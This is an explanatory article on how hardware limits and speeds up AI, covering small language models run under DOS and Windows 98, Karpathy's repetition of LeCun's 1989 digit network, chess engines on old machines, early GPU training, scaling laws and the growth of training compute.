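| ThinkPad T42 laptop (2004) | 1.7 GHz | 2 GB | 332 | 11.6 | 4.42 | 1.71 |
| ThinkPad X61 laptop (2007) | 2.0 GHz | 4 GB | 172 | 5.26 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
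| ThinkPad X301 laptop (2008) | 1.4 GHz | 8 GB | 172 | 5.30 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| ThinkPad X13 laptop (2020) | 1.7 GHz | 16 GB | 386 | 10.5 | 3.89 | 1.53 |
| Ryzen 5 desktop (2024) | 3.8 GHz | 128 GB | 927 | 16.0 | – | – |

Up to 2004, each increase in memory let a machine run a larger model. All four models fit in 2 GB, and memory beyond that made no visible difference. The X301 has twice the memory of the X61 but ran three of the four models at almost the same speed. The desktop could not load the two largest models, despite having 64 times the memory of the T42. Yeo suspects a bug, perhaps in the DOS extender, the software that lets DOS programs use more than 640 kilobytes.

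Storing each parameter in fewer bits also reduces the memory a model needs. *vellm*, another adaptation of the same program for MS-DOS, uses 8-bit parameters and runs the 15-million-parameter model on a machine with 24 MB, so Yeo's 486, with 32 MB, had enough memory to run it this way.

Extra memory can raise speed indirectly, by letting a program avoid reading data from disk or letting a server hold more users' caches at once. The gain depends on how much memory the program lacked, so the ratio of two memory sizes can't predict it.

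### What does multiply

For a fixed budget, the quantities that do multiply are these:

total operations = peak speed per chip × chips × time × share of peak achieved

chips = budget ÷ price per chip

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the first line in 2022 as a way to estimate how much computing went into a model when its developer hadn't said. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies it to ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. Its developers reported about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, whose peak is 125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. If training reached 30% of that peak, the total is

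2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

The second line converts a budget into a number of chips. At the median server price of $40,555 per GPU, $10 million buys about 246 H100s. Running for 30 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they do about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Doubling any one of the budget, the running time or the share of peak achieved doubles the total, and so does halving the price per GPU.

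Price-performance is peak speed divided by price, so multiplying a budget by the gain in price-performance and then by the gain in speed per chip counts the chip's speed twice.

Epoch AI has fitted growth rates to three factors that multiply to give the training compute of the largest runs since 2018. Peak speed per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Their product is about 3.6, while a direct fit to total training compute gives 4.2. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers don't disclose every figure for every model. Measured in logarithms, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, and using more chips for longer accounts for the rest.

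The total says how much arithmetic a machine can do, but a particular program may spend its time waiting for data instead. Its running time is roughly

running time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

This is the roofline rule written as a time. The larger term sets the time because a chip can usually fetch the next numbers while it multiplies the current ones. If fetching and multiplying don't overlap at all, the time is the sum of the two terms, which is at most twice the larger one.

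Gains in arithmetic speed and bandwidth therefore don't multiply with each other either. If one rises 100-fold and the other 60,000-fold, the product is 6 million, but a program speeds up only by a factor between 100 and 60,000. The factor depends on which of the two limited the program before and after the gains.

*Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* gives quick order-of-magnitude estimates of how fast one 7-billion-parameter model runs on laptops from 2011 to 2025. The 2011 laptop read a prompt at 2.0 tokens a second and wrote new text at 1.9. The 2025 laptop read at 36 and wrote at 10.5, so reading sped up 18-fold and writing between five- and sixfold. Arithmetic speed probably limited both tasks on the old laptop. On the new one, memory speed probably limits writing, because each token requires fetching 3.8 GB of parameters, or about 40 GB a second. Raising the number of threads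 from four to 16 made the new laptop read 15% faster but write no faster.

These gains could not have been predicted from clock rates. In the same test, a 2018 laptop with a rated clock of 1.8 GHz read prompts eight times as fast as the 2011 machine, which is rated at 2.8 GHz.

### The share of peak achieved

The last term in the formula, model FLOP utilisation, is the number of operations the model needs divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

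Some of the shortfall arises because specification sheets overstate the speed most chips can reach. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s and B200s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak, while Google's TPUs get closer to 95%. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that an Nvidia L40S reached 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOP/s when multiplying two very large matrices, which is about the easiest work for a GPU. Two of Nvidia's gaming cards reached 103% and 108% of their advertised speed on similar tests, probably because they ran at a higher clock rate than the one their ratings are based on.

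Real training falls further short, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large training runs, and Pedersen and colleagues call 35–50% healthy. Several figures from 2026 are well below that. Nvidia found that training on a group of its own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The Information reports that xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, was getting about 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. At that rate, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful arithmetic as about 140,000 would at 40%.

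These percentages can also be wrong. One training job on 288 GPUs at Nvidia reported 54%, which made it look like one of the company's best, but counters built into the chips showed less than 26%. The training software had overestimated how many operations the model needed.

The terms in the formula aren't fully independent, because adding chips eventually lowers the share of its peak speed that each one achieves. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that beyond a certain size of training run, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reaches that point at a smaller scale than the older A100, because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and connections did. A faster chip can therefore achieve a lower share of its peak and still do more work.

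A chip uses the smallest share of its peak computing speed when it generates text for one user. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation*, ran a speech model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model on a single H100. With software that handled one request at a time, the model produced 52.7 tokens a second and used 0.096% of the chip's peak. With 512 requests in progress at once, the same model on the same chip produced 5,694 tokens a second, 108 times as many, and used 9.95% of the peak.

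Memory bandwidth explains only part of the low starting figure. An H100 can move 3.35 TB of data a second, and 8 billion parameters at 16 bits take 16 GB, so bandwidth limits one user to about 209 tokens a second. The simpler software reached a quarter of that rate.

Gains from raising the share are limited because it cannot exceed 100%. Going from 20% to 50%, for example, is a one-time gain of 2.5-fold. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has estimates, the share grew about 1.1-fold a year, much more slowly than the other terms.

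### The DOS test, 486 to Ryzen

Yeo's smallest model ran 446 times as fast on the 2024 desktop as on the 486. Hsia's method multiplies the clock ratio of 58 by the memory ratio of about 4,000, so it predicts a gain of over 230,000, about 500 times too large. The correct factors are the clock ratio of 58 and a 7.7-fold increase in the work done per clock cycle.

That second factor is surprisingly small. A token takes about 520,000 operations, two for each parameter. The 486 therefore delivered about 1.1 MFLOP/s, or one operation every 61 cycles, and the desktop about 480 MFLOP/s, or one every eight cycles. The desktop can theoretically do 192 operations on 32-bit numbers per cycle, twice its 64-bit rate. It ran at about 0.07% of that peak because the program uses one core and no instructions that work on several numbers at once.

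The larger model's results rule out memory speed as the cause. It has 58 times as many parameters as the small one and ran 58 times slower on the desktop, so the processor did arithmetic at the same rate for both. At the larger model's 16 tokens a second, the processor read only about 1 GB a second from memory, which is very little for a modern PC. Faster memory would not have sped up this program, and more cores would have helped only if someone had rewritten it to use them.

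The T42 laptop of 2004 and the X13 laptop of 2020 both have a rated clock of 1.7 GHz. The X13 would score eight times higher on Hsia's index because it has eight times the memory. But when running Yeo's program, it was 17% faster than the T42 on the smallest model and about 10% slower on the other three. On the 15-million-parameter model, both completed roughly one operation every five cycles. The improvements in chip design over those sixteen years were mainly extra cores and wider vector instructions, which Yeo's program could not use.

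The clock rates in the table are the makers' ratings, and a laptop running DOS may run at a different clock rate. The ratings alone can't explain why the 2007 and 2008 laptops ran at about half the speed of the T42, and Yeo doesn't give a reason.

Other tests of the same models fall in the same range. In EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*, a Pentium II ran the smallest model at 39 tokens a second, between the speeds of Yeo's Pentium MMX and Pentium III. *vellm* lists 0.27 tokens a second for the 15-million-parameter model on an 83 MHz Pentium OverDrive, an upgrade chip for 486 PCs, and about 96 on a modern Linux computer, a gain of about 360-fold. The Linux computer was about six times as fast as Yeo's desktop, but the machines were different and the Linux test used 8-bit parameters.

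### LeCun's 1989 network, repeated in 2022

All these small models run on code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2022 he also repeated Yann LeCun's 1989 experiment in digit recognition. The network was tiny, with 9,760 parameters and about 64,000 multiply-adds per image. LeCun's group showed it 7,291 images 23 times each, for a total of 167,693 presentations.

The Sun-4/260 averaged an estimated 0.25 MFLOP/s over the three-day training run, or about 8% of its peak. A forward pass takes two operations per multiply-add, and computing the corrections takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so each presentation needs about 384,000 operations and the whole run about 64 billion. The true rate is somewhat higher because the group used a more elaborate training method than this count assumes.

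The signal-processing chip that ran the finished network came closer to its peak speed. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a second version of the network, with 98,442 connections, which took about three days to train on a newer Sun, the SPARCstation 1. At 30 digits a second, the chip ran at about 24% of its peak, a share that many training runs in 2026 don't reach.

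Yet the complete system read only 10 to 12 digits a second, because the same chip first shrank each image to 16 by 16 pixels. Subtracting the classification time leaves 50 to 67 milliseconds per digit for everything else, so even instant classification would have raised the rate to only 15 to 20 digits a second.

Karpathy rewrote the training program in PyTorch, a modern software library, and ran it on the processor of a MacBook Air laptop. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy used 7,291 from a later collection, scaled down to the same size. He also had to guess some details missing from the 1989 paper. Training took about 90 seconds instead of three days, nearly 3,000 times as fast. The retrained network got 4.09% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.00% for the original, which is close given the different data.

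The laptop delivered about 0.7 GFLOP/s. Its clock ran at roughly 3.2 GHz, about 190 times as fast as the Sun workstation's, and it did about 15 times as much work per cycle. The speedup is again the product of these two factors. Karpathy thought the speedup could have been larger, because PyTorch did not yet support the laptop's graphics and neural-network hardware.

Then Karpathy tried an A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2020, and training took longer than on the laptop. At its 32-bit peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s, the A100 would have finished the whole run in about three milliseconds. The run took over 90 seconds, so the chip averaged less than 0.004% of its peak.

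This happened because the network was small and the program adjusted its parameters after every image, so each of the 167,693 steps had to wait for the one before. Each step has 384,000 operations, which would take the ordinary cores of an H100 about 11 cycles. The fixed delay in starting each small calculation on a GPU is far longer than that.

Karpathy estimated that processing all the images together on a GPU would make training another 100 times as fast, or about 300,000 times as fast as in 1989. Wang and colleagues measured about the same 100-fold gain from batching. But processing the images together would change the experiment, because the network would get one adjustment per pass instead of 7,291 and would probably need many more passes to learn as much.

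Faster hardware running the same program makes the same mistakes sooner. To reduce the errors, Karpathy added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989, keeping the network the same size:

| Version | Passes over the images | Test images wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1989) | 23 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's repetition | 23 | 4.09% |
| With a loss function suited to choosing among ten digits | 23 | 4.38% |
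| Also with AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 3.59% |
| Also with images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout, which switches off random units in training, and simpler units | 80 | 1.59% |

Together the changes cut errors by about 60%. They made training take almost four times as long, which on the Sun would have meant nearly 12 days instead of three, but they did not increase the time needed to read a digit. The new loss function made the test result slightly worse at first because the network had begun to memorise its training images, a problem that the later changes mostly countered.

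Training on 50,000 images instead of 7,291 also lowered the error rate, to 2.74% for the unimproved network and 1.25% for the one with all the newer methods. But the unimproved run made 100 passes over the larger set, so it processed about 30 times as many images as the original run, counting repeats.

Each of these runs was possible in 1989, but finding out which changes worked took many runs. A single run would have taken between three days and three months on the Sun, and took between 90 seconds and about 45 minutes on the laptop.

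## Could a 1990s computer have run or trained modern AI?

Karpathy could repeat LeCun's experiment on a laptop because the 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 parameters. Even a small chatbot today has about a billion. A 1990s computer might be able to run a model of that size, but it could not train one.

### Running a finished model

In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI models on ordinary computers, bought a Windows 98 PC on eBay for £118.88. It had a 350 MHz Pentium II processor and 128 MB of memory. The engineers took Karpathy's program for running language models, about 700 lines of C, and compiled it on the PC with a 26-year-old compiler. They mainly had to declare all variables at the start of each function, as older versions of C require.

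| Parameters | Tokens per second | Time for 500 tokens | What a model of this size can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 13 seconds | simple story sentences that soon stop making sense together |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 8 minutes | short, mostly coherent children's stories |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | 15 hours | conversation, summaries and simple questions, with frequent mistakes |

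Karpathy trained the two smaller models on TinyStories, a collection of simple tales that researchers had generated with much larger language models. Both can write only children's stories. The largest is Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model. A forum post, *is it possible to prevent agi*, recommends several models that run on a home PC, including a similar one from Google, and says that in most conversations they seem "at least as smart as a fifth grader". This is one enthusiast's impression, and it is probably generous for a model with a billion parameters.

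The billion-parameter speed is an estimate. The model doesn't fit in the PC's 128 MB of memory, so EXO Labs timed a piece that did fit and combined the result with tests of the disk. At 0.0093 tokens a second, each token takes 108 seconds, and in that time the PC has to read the whole model from disk. With one byte per parameter, it would have to read about 9 MB a second, which a late-1990s disk could do. Four bytes per parameter would require 37 MB a second, which is probably too fast for such a disk. If the disk read that larger model at 10 MB a second, the 500-token answer would take more than two days instead of 15 hours.

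Running larger models would be impractical. The Pentium II did about 31 million operations a second on the 15-million-parameter model. A trillion-parameter mixture of experts with 30 billion active parameters needs 60 billion operations per token. At that speed, each token would take about half an hour and a 500-token answer would take 11 days. Many current models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and 10,000 tokens would take seven months. The PC would also need 500 GB of disk space, or dozens of drives.

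The largest computers of the time came much closer. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, was the first supercomputer to pass 10¹² FLOP/s on LINPACK. In 1997 it had about 600 GB of memory, enough to hold the same trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. In theory it could have produced up to 17 tokens a second, faster than most people read, though delays in passing data among its thousands of processors would have reduced that considerably. Supercomputers of this class cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Someone who could afford one and had the trained parameters could therefore have run something like a modern chatbot for a single user in 1997.

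### Training one

Nobody had those parameters, and finding them takes far more arithmetic. Computing the corrections triples the cost of each token, from two operations per parameter to six, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations to train. It writes fluent paragraphs but often contradicts itself within a page, and is very weak by 2026 standards.

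LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that the Unix workstations of 1990s machine-learning research typically managed 10 MFLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10²¹ operations takes

10²¹ ÷ 10⁷ = 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3.2 million years

ASCI Red, at 10¹² FLOP/s, would have needed 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. If it had started in 1997, it would finish around 2029. A single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would need about a month.

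Connecting many workstations would not have helped much. Training GPT-2 in a year would have required 3.2 million of them, and networks of the time could not have moved the corrections between them quickly enough. The machines would have cost about $59 billion if each was a SPARCstation 10 at its $18,495 starting price. A single workstation also could not have held the model in memory for training. GPT-2 needs at least 9 GB by Gholami and colleagues' rule of six bytes per trained parameter, and a SPARCstation 10 could hold at most 512 MB.

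Text was scarce too. With 10²¹ operations, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can train on about 110 billion tokens, counting repeats. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. The British National Corpus, completed in 1994 and then one of the largest collections of English, has 100 million words. A training run of this size would have repeated it more than 800 times, and the network would have started memorising sentences long before the end. The shortage of text eased as the web grew in the late 1990s, well before the shortage of computing power did.

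### The view that only knowledge was missing

These calculations assume today's methods, and several prominent people have argued that much better methods are possible. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?* (2007) that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. Thirty years earlier, in 1977, AI programs typically ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

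Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made a milder claim in 1995. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he says that psychological theories such as Freud's and Piaget's were too complex to test by watching people in a laboratory, but that computers had become "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds". Simulating a theory of the mind well enough to study it falls far short of matching a person.

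Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the boldest version of this claim. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that it would not surprise him if "human ingenuity asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995" (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Yudkowsky thought it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get fairly close to that limit. He added that a superintelligence could probably achieve AGI on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982.

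McCarthy's reason is that when a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to do as well as a person, its programmers have not understood the mechanisms that make the task easy. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, illustrates how much this can matter. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly or by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower. Today's neural networks may also use far more computation than their tasks require.

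Failure to find an efficient program never counts decisively against the view, because nobody can list all the programs that have not been written. We can still set some minimum requirements. A 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, and Byrnes doubts that this could hold the knowledge a program would need to do what people do. Another writer objected that a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed would exceed the chip's clock speed, which Byrnes also finds plausible. Most home computers of 1995 had no more than 16 MB either, so the memory objection applies to Yudkowsky's more modest claim too, unless the program could work largely from disk.

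Byrnes, who is optimistic about efficient software, gives a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed after a few years of refinement. But his estimates allow up to 100 billion bits (12.5 GB) of learned information and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about 40 million times the measured speed of a 1993 Gateway. He calls that speed more than enough, so the real requirement may be lower, but it would have to be millions of times lower for the 1995 computer to meet it. His estimates also cover only running such a system after someone has worked out how to build it.

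### A test on chess

Chess is one of the few areas where old and new programs can do exactly the same job. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. McCarthy criticized such programs for "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" and predicted that better understanding would one day allow human-level play with far less computation.

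*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* is part of a series of home experiments from 2020 and 2021 that tested this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. The experimenter simulated older hardware by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine on a modern PC. Stockfish then played thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. The experimenter used published benchmarks to identify which old processor could have examined as many positions in tournament time.

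The Elo ratings here measure players' strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the available game points. Kasparov's rating was around 2,850.

| Computer speed (MIPS) | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost in the last halving of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 69,907 | 3,375 | 32 |
| 546 | 3,125 | 56 |
| 68 | 2,831 | 124 |
| 17 | 2,470 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1,910 | 309 |

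A 100 MHz 486 from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS, so a home computer with the right program could have played at roughly Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish at about 6,200 positions a second, roughly 1/32,000 of Deep Blue's rate, although the two programs count positions slightly differently.

The experiment gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which practically no 486 owner had, but the experimenter found that extra memory helps only a little. The year assigned to each processor could also be off by up to two, but neither problem is big enough to change the result. The last column of the table matters more for McCarthy's claim, because each halving of speed reduces playing strength more than the one before. Stockfish would still have reached grandmaster strength on a 33 MHz 486 from 1990, at 27 MIPS, but its advantage over the programs of the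 day shrinks on a 386. Better software can replace a lot of hardware only if the machine is already fast enough.

The experimenter also ran the reverse test, playing Rebel 6, a 486-era program, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so new hardware alone was not enough for the old software to catch up. Because Rebel never won or drew, the match doesn't show how large the gap is.

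This doesn't show that software mattered more than hardware, even in chess. Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner, Fritz, used. Hardware improvements since then have cut the cost of winning it well over 1,000-fold. Stockfish's programmers also relied on those improvements, because they chose which changes to keep by having volunteers' computers play many millions of test games. In 1994, acquiring the missing knowledge this way would have been hopelessly slow.

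### Why chess may be a special case

A chess program that considers *b* moves at each turn and looks *d* turns ahead has to examine about *b*^*d* positions. Programs of the early 1980s had an effective *b* of about 5.5, after discarding moves that could not affect the result. If better judgement about which moves to ignore lowered *b* to 2, a search 10 turns deep would examine 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, positions instead of 5.5¹⁰, or about 25 million. This modest improvement in judgement would reduce the work by a factor of about 25,000, and the reduction would be larger for deeper searches.

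A neural network has no such tree to prune when it produces a token. It does a fixed number of multiplications, and storing numbers in fewer bits or skipping some of the parameters reduces the work by a fixed factor. For some tasks, such as adding two numbers, the obvious method is already close to the best possible. Solvers for logic puzzles also search through trees and, like chess programs, benefit from better algorithms. In 2020, new solvers on 20-year-old computers slightly outperformed 20-year-old solvers on new ones.

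Chess also requires almost no knowledge of the world. Its rules fit on a page, and a program can work out the consequences of any move from them. A program that answers medical questions or recognises a dog has to store what it has learned, and the storage it needs depends more on the subject than on the programmer's skill. Even in chess, learned knowledge suited slow machines less well. Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000.

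### The first neural networks trained on GPUs

By the late 1980s, researchers had most of the basic techniques for neural networks, but the field then stalled for over a decade. LeCun blames slow computers, the cost of collecting labelled examples and the lack of shared software. Training even a simple network to read handwriting could take weeks.

GPUs greatly reduced the first of those problems. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University trained networks on an Nvidia GTX 280, a video game graphics card, up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core PC processor. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The networks learned from unlabelled data, and the main result of their paper was the speedup.

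A year later Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, used the same model of card to read handwritten digits. Their network got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, a record at the time. The card trained networks about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The largest network took nearly five days to train, and at that ratio an ordinary processor would have needed more than six months.

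This is the clearest evidence for the hardware side, because Cireşan's group deliberately used plain backpropagation, the 1980s method of working out corrections layer by layer. They added bigger networks with more layers and a large supply of slightly distorted copies of the training digits. Yudkowsky argues that big networks didn't work for a long time because the corrections died out or exploded as they passed through many layers, and that a method from about 2006 for preparing the layers one at a time began to solve this. Cireşan's network had six layers and no such preparation, so the old method was good enough when given enough arithmetic, at least on this fairly easy task.

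AlexNet changed most researchers' minds in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained it on two GTX 580 gaming cards for a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. LeCun reports that the error rate, the share of photographs for which all five of an entry's allowed guesses were wrong, fell from 25% to 16%. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in a LeCun network from 1998.

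Understanding AI says the GPUs were hundreds of times as fast as an ordinary processor. That is probably too high as a comparison of the hardware, and the 70-fold and 40-fold figures may be too, because all three depend on how well someone tuned the program for the slower chip. In 2010, Intel researchers tuned 14 programs for both a GTX 280 and an Intel desktop processor and found the GPU only 2.5 times as fast on average, though Intel had a product to defend. The practical difference was still large for a researcher in 2012, because Krizhevsky's GPU code was fast and available for free.

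AlexNet is also weaker evidence than Cireşan's network that hardware alone was missing. It used simpler units and dropout, two newer methods that LeCun credits with making deep networks easier to train. It also needed ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009. Li first planned to have students label the photographs, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Paying people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks cut that to two years.

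Earlier fast hardware for neural networks had no such effect. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran a digit-reading network about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. But it stored each parameter with only 6 bits of precision and could only run networks that a workstation had already spent days or weeks training. The group eventually replaced it with software on ordinary signal-processing chips.

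The arithmetic for AlexNet itself was available in the 1990s, at a price. The network does about 720 million multiply-adds per image, and training showed it 1.2 million images 90 times each. At six operations per multiply-add, that comes to

6 × 720 million × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

A 10 MFLOP/s workstation would have needed about 1,500 years to train AlexNet. ASCI Red could have done it in five or six days, about as long as Krizhevsky's two gaming cards took, but its owners had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons. In 1997 there was also no ImageNet to train on, and little reason to expect that a network a thousand times larger than those of the time would work. By 2012 a graduate student could test such a network on about a thousand dollars' worth of graphics cards.

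## How much AI capability extra computing buys

When Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in 2012, nobody could predict how much better a network ten times larger would be. Researchers have since found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. It is harder to say what a lower error adds to a model's abilities, or how much of AI's progress comes from compute rather than better methods.

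### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, also called its loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates this error to training compute:

error = floor + *k* ÷ compute^*a*

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant *k* and the exponent *a* come from training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. According to Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, *a* lies between about 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide range of models. Only the part of the error above the floor shrinks:

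| Exponent | Fall in error above the floor from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times |
| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 29% | 100 times |

Researchers at Bell Labs, where LeCun worked, were already fitting curves like these in 1993. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made them central to language models in 2020, finding an exponent of about 0.05 and recommending that developers spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in 2022. They fitted separate terms for the number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *D*:

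error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *P*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

Training compute is proportional to *PD*, so for a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. If both exponents equal *β*, the error is lowest when the last two terms are equal, which keeps *P* and *D* in a constant ratio. Each then grows with the square root of compute, and the error above the floor falls as compute^(−*β*/2), or about compute^(−0.15) for *β* near 0.3.

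Hoffmann's team tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much compute. By the formula, Chinchilla's error is about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between more parameters and more tokens, would lower it to about 1.87. That would cut the part above the floor by 29% but the total by less than 4%. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but the general picture has not changed.

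### From error to ability

Models separated by a factor of ten in compute usually differ noticeably in what they can do, even though a 4% fall in error sounds small. One reason is that the error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word tests geography. A model that has learned spelling and grammar has already made most of the easy improvements, so the remaining gains come disproportionately from facts and reasoning.

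Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of such tasks. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Halving the rate of mistakes from 10% to 5% triples the success rate on the long task, but raises the score on a test of single steps by only five percentage points. The same improvement would barely change the score on an easy test that the model already passes.

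Developers can also change a model's abilities without changing where it sits on the curve. The main example is reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the best models with an index that combines many tests. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scaling law for next-token error does not predict that difference.

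The extra tokens also take compute, so part of the faster rise came from using compute at a different stage. In either case, each year the index has risen by a roughly constant number of points while training compute has grown by a roughly constant factor, so each further point takes more compute than the last.

### How fast training compute grew

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published from 1952 to 2022. Their results divide at about 2010:

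| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months (range 17–29) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 6 months (range 4–9) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, unusually large systems | 16 | 10 months (range 8–17) | 2.3× |

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law, as one would expect if researchers kept using whatever machine their department could afford. After 2010, it grew much faster than hardware improved, so developers must have been using more chips or running them for longer. The change was gradual, and starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changes the result.

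The third row is less certain because Sevilla and colleagues chose the unusually large systems, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, partly by intuition, and they say the data allow other interpretations. Separating these systems from the rest explains why earlier studies disagreed. A 2018 analysis by OpenAI, based on 15 systems, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11-fold a year. Another researcher then found a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Small samples that mix a few very large systems with many ordinary ones can produce either result, depending on the years they cover.

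Training compute has continued to grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for AI models in general, and fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models (with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold). At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

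### What produced the growth

Causes that multiply can be compared by their logarithms:

share of growth = log(growth from one cause) ÷ log(total growth)

The speed a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so its share of fivefold growth is log 1.49 ÷ log 5, or 25%. Epoch AI estimates that the time the largest models spend training has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for another 21%. Larger purchases of chips, together with anything the other two estimates miss, have to supply the rest:

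| Cause | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More speed per dollar of chips | 1.49× | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| More money spent on chips, and other causes | 2.4× | 54% |

These rates cover different periods, and varying either the 1.49 or the fivefold figure within its 90% interval puts the hardware share anywhere from about a fifth to a third. But the rates are roughly consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the cost of training the largest models has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate.

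Epoch AI notes that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than total world compute has grown. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth factor for the largest training runs.

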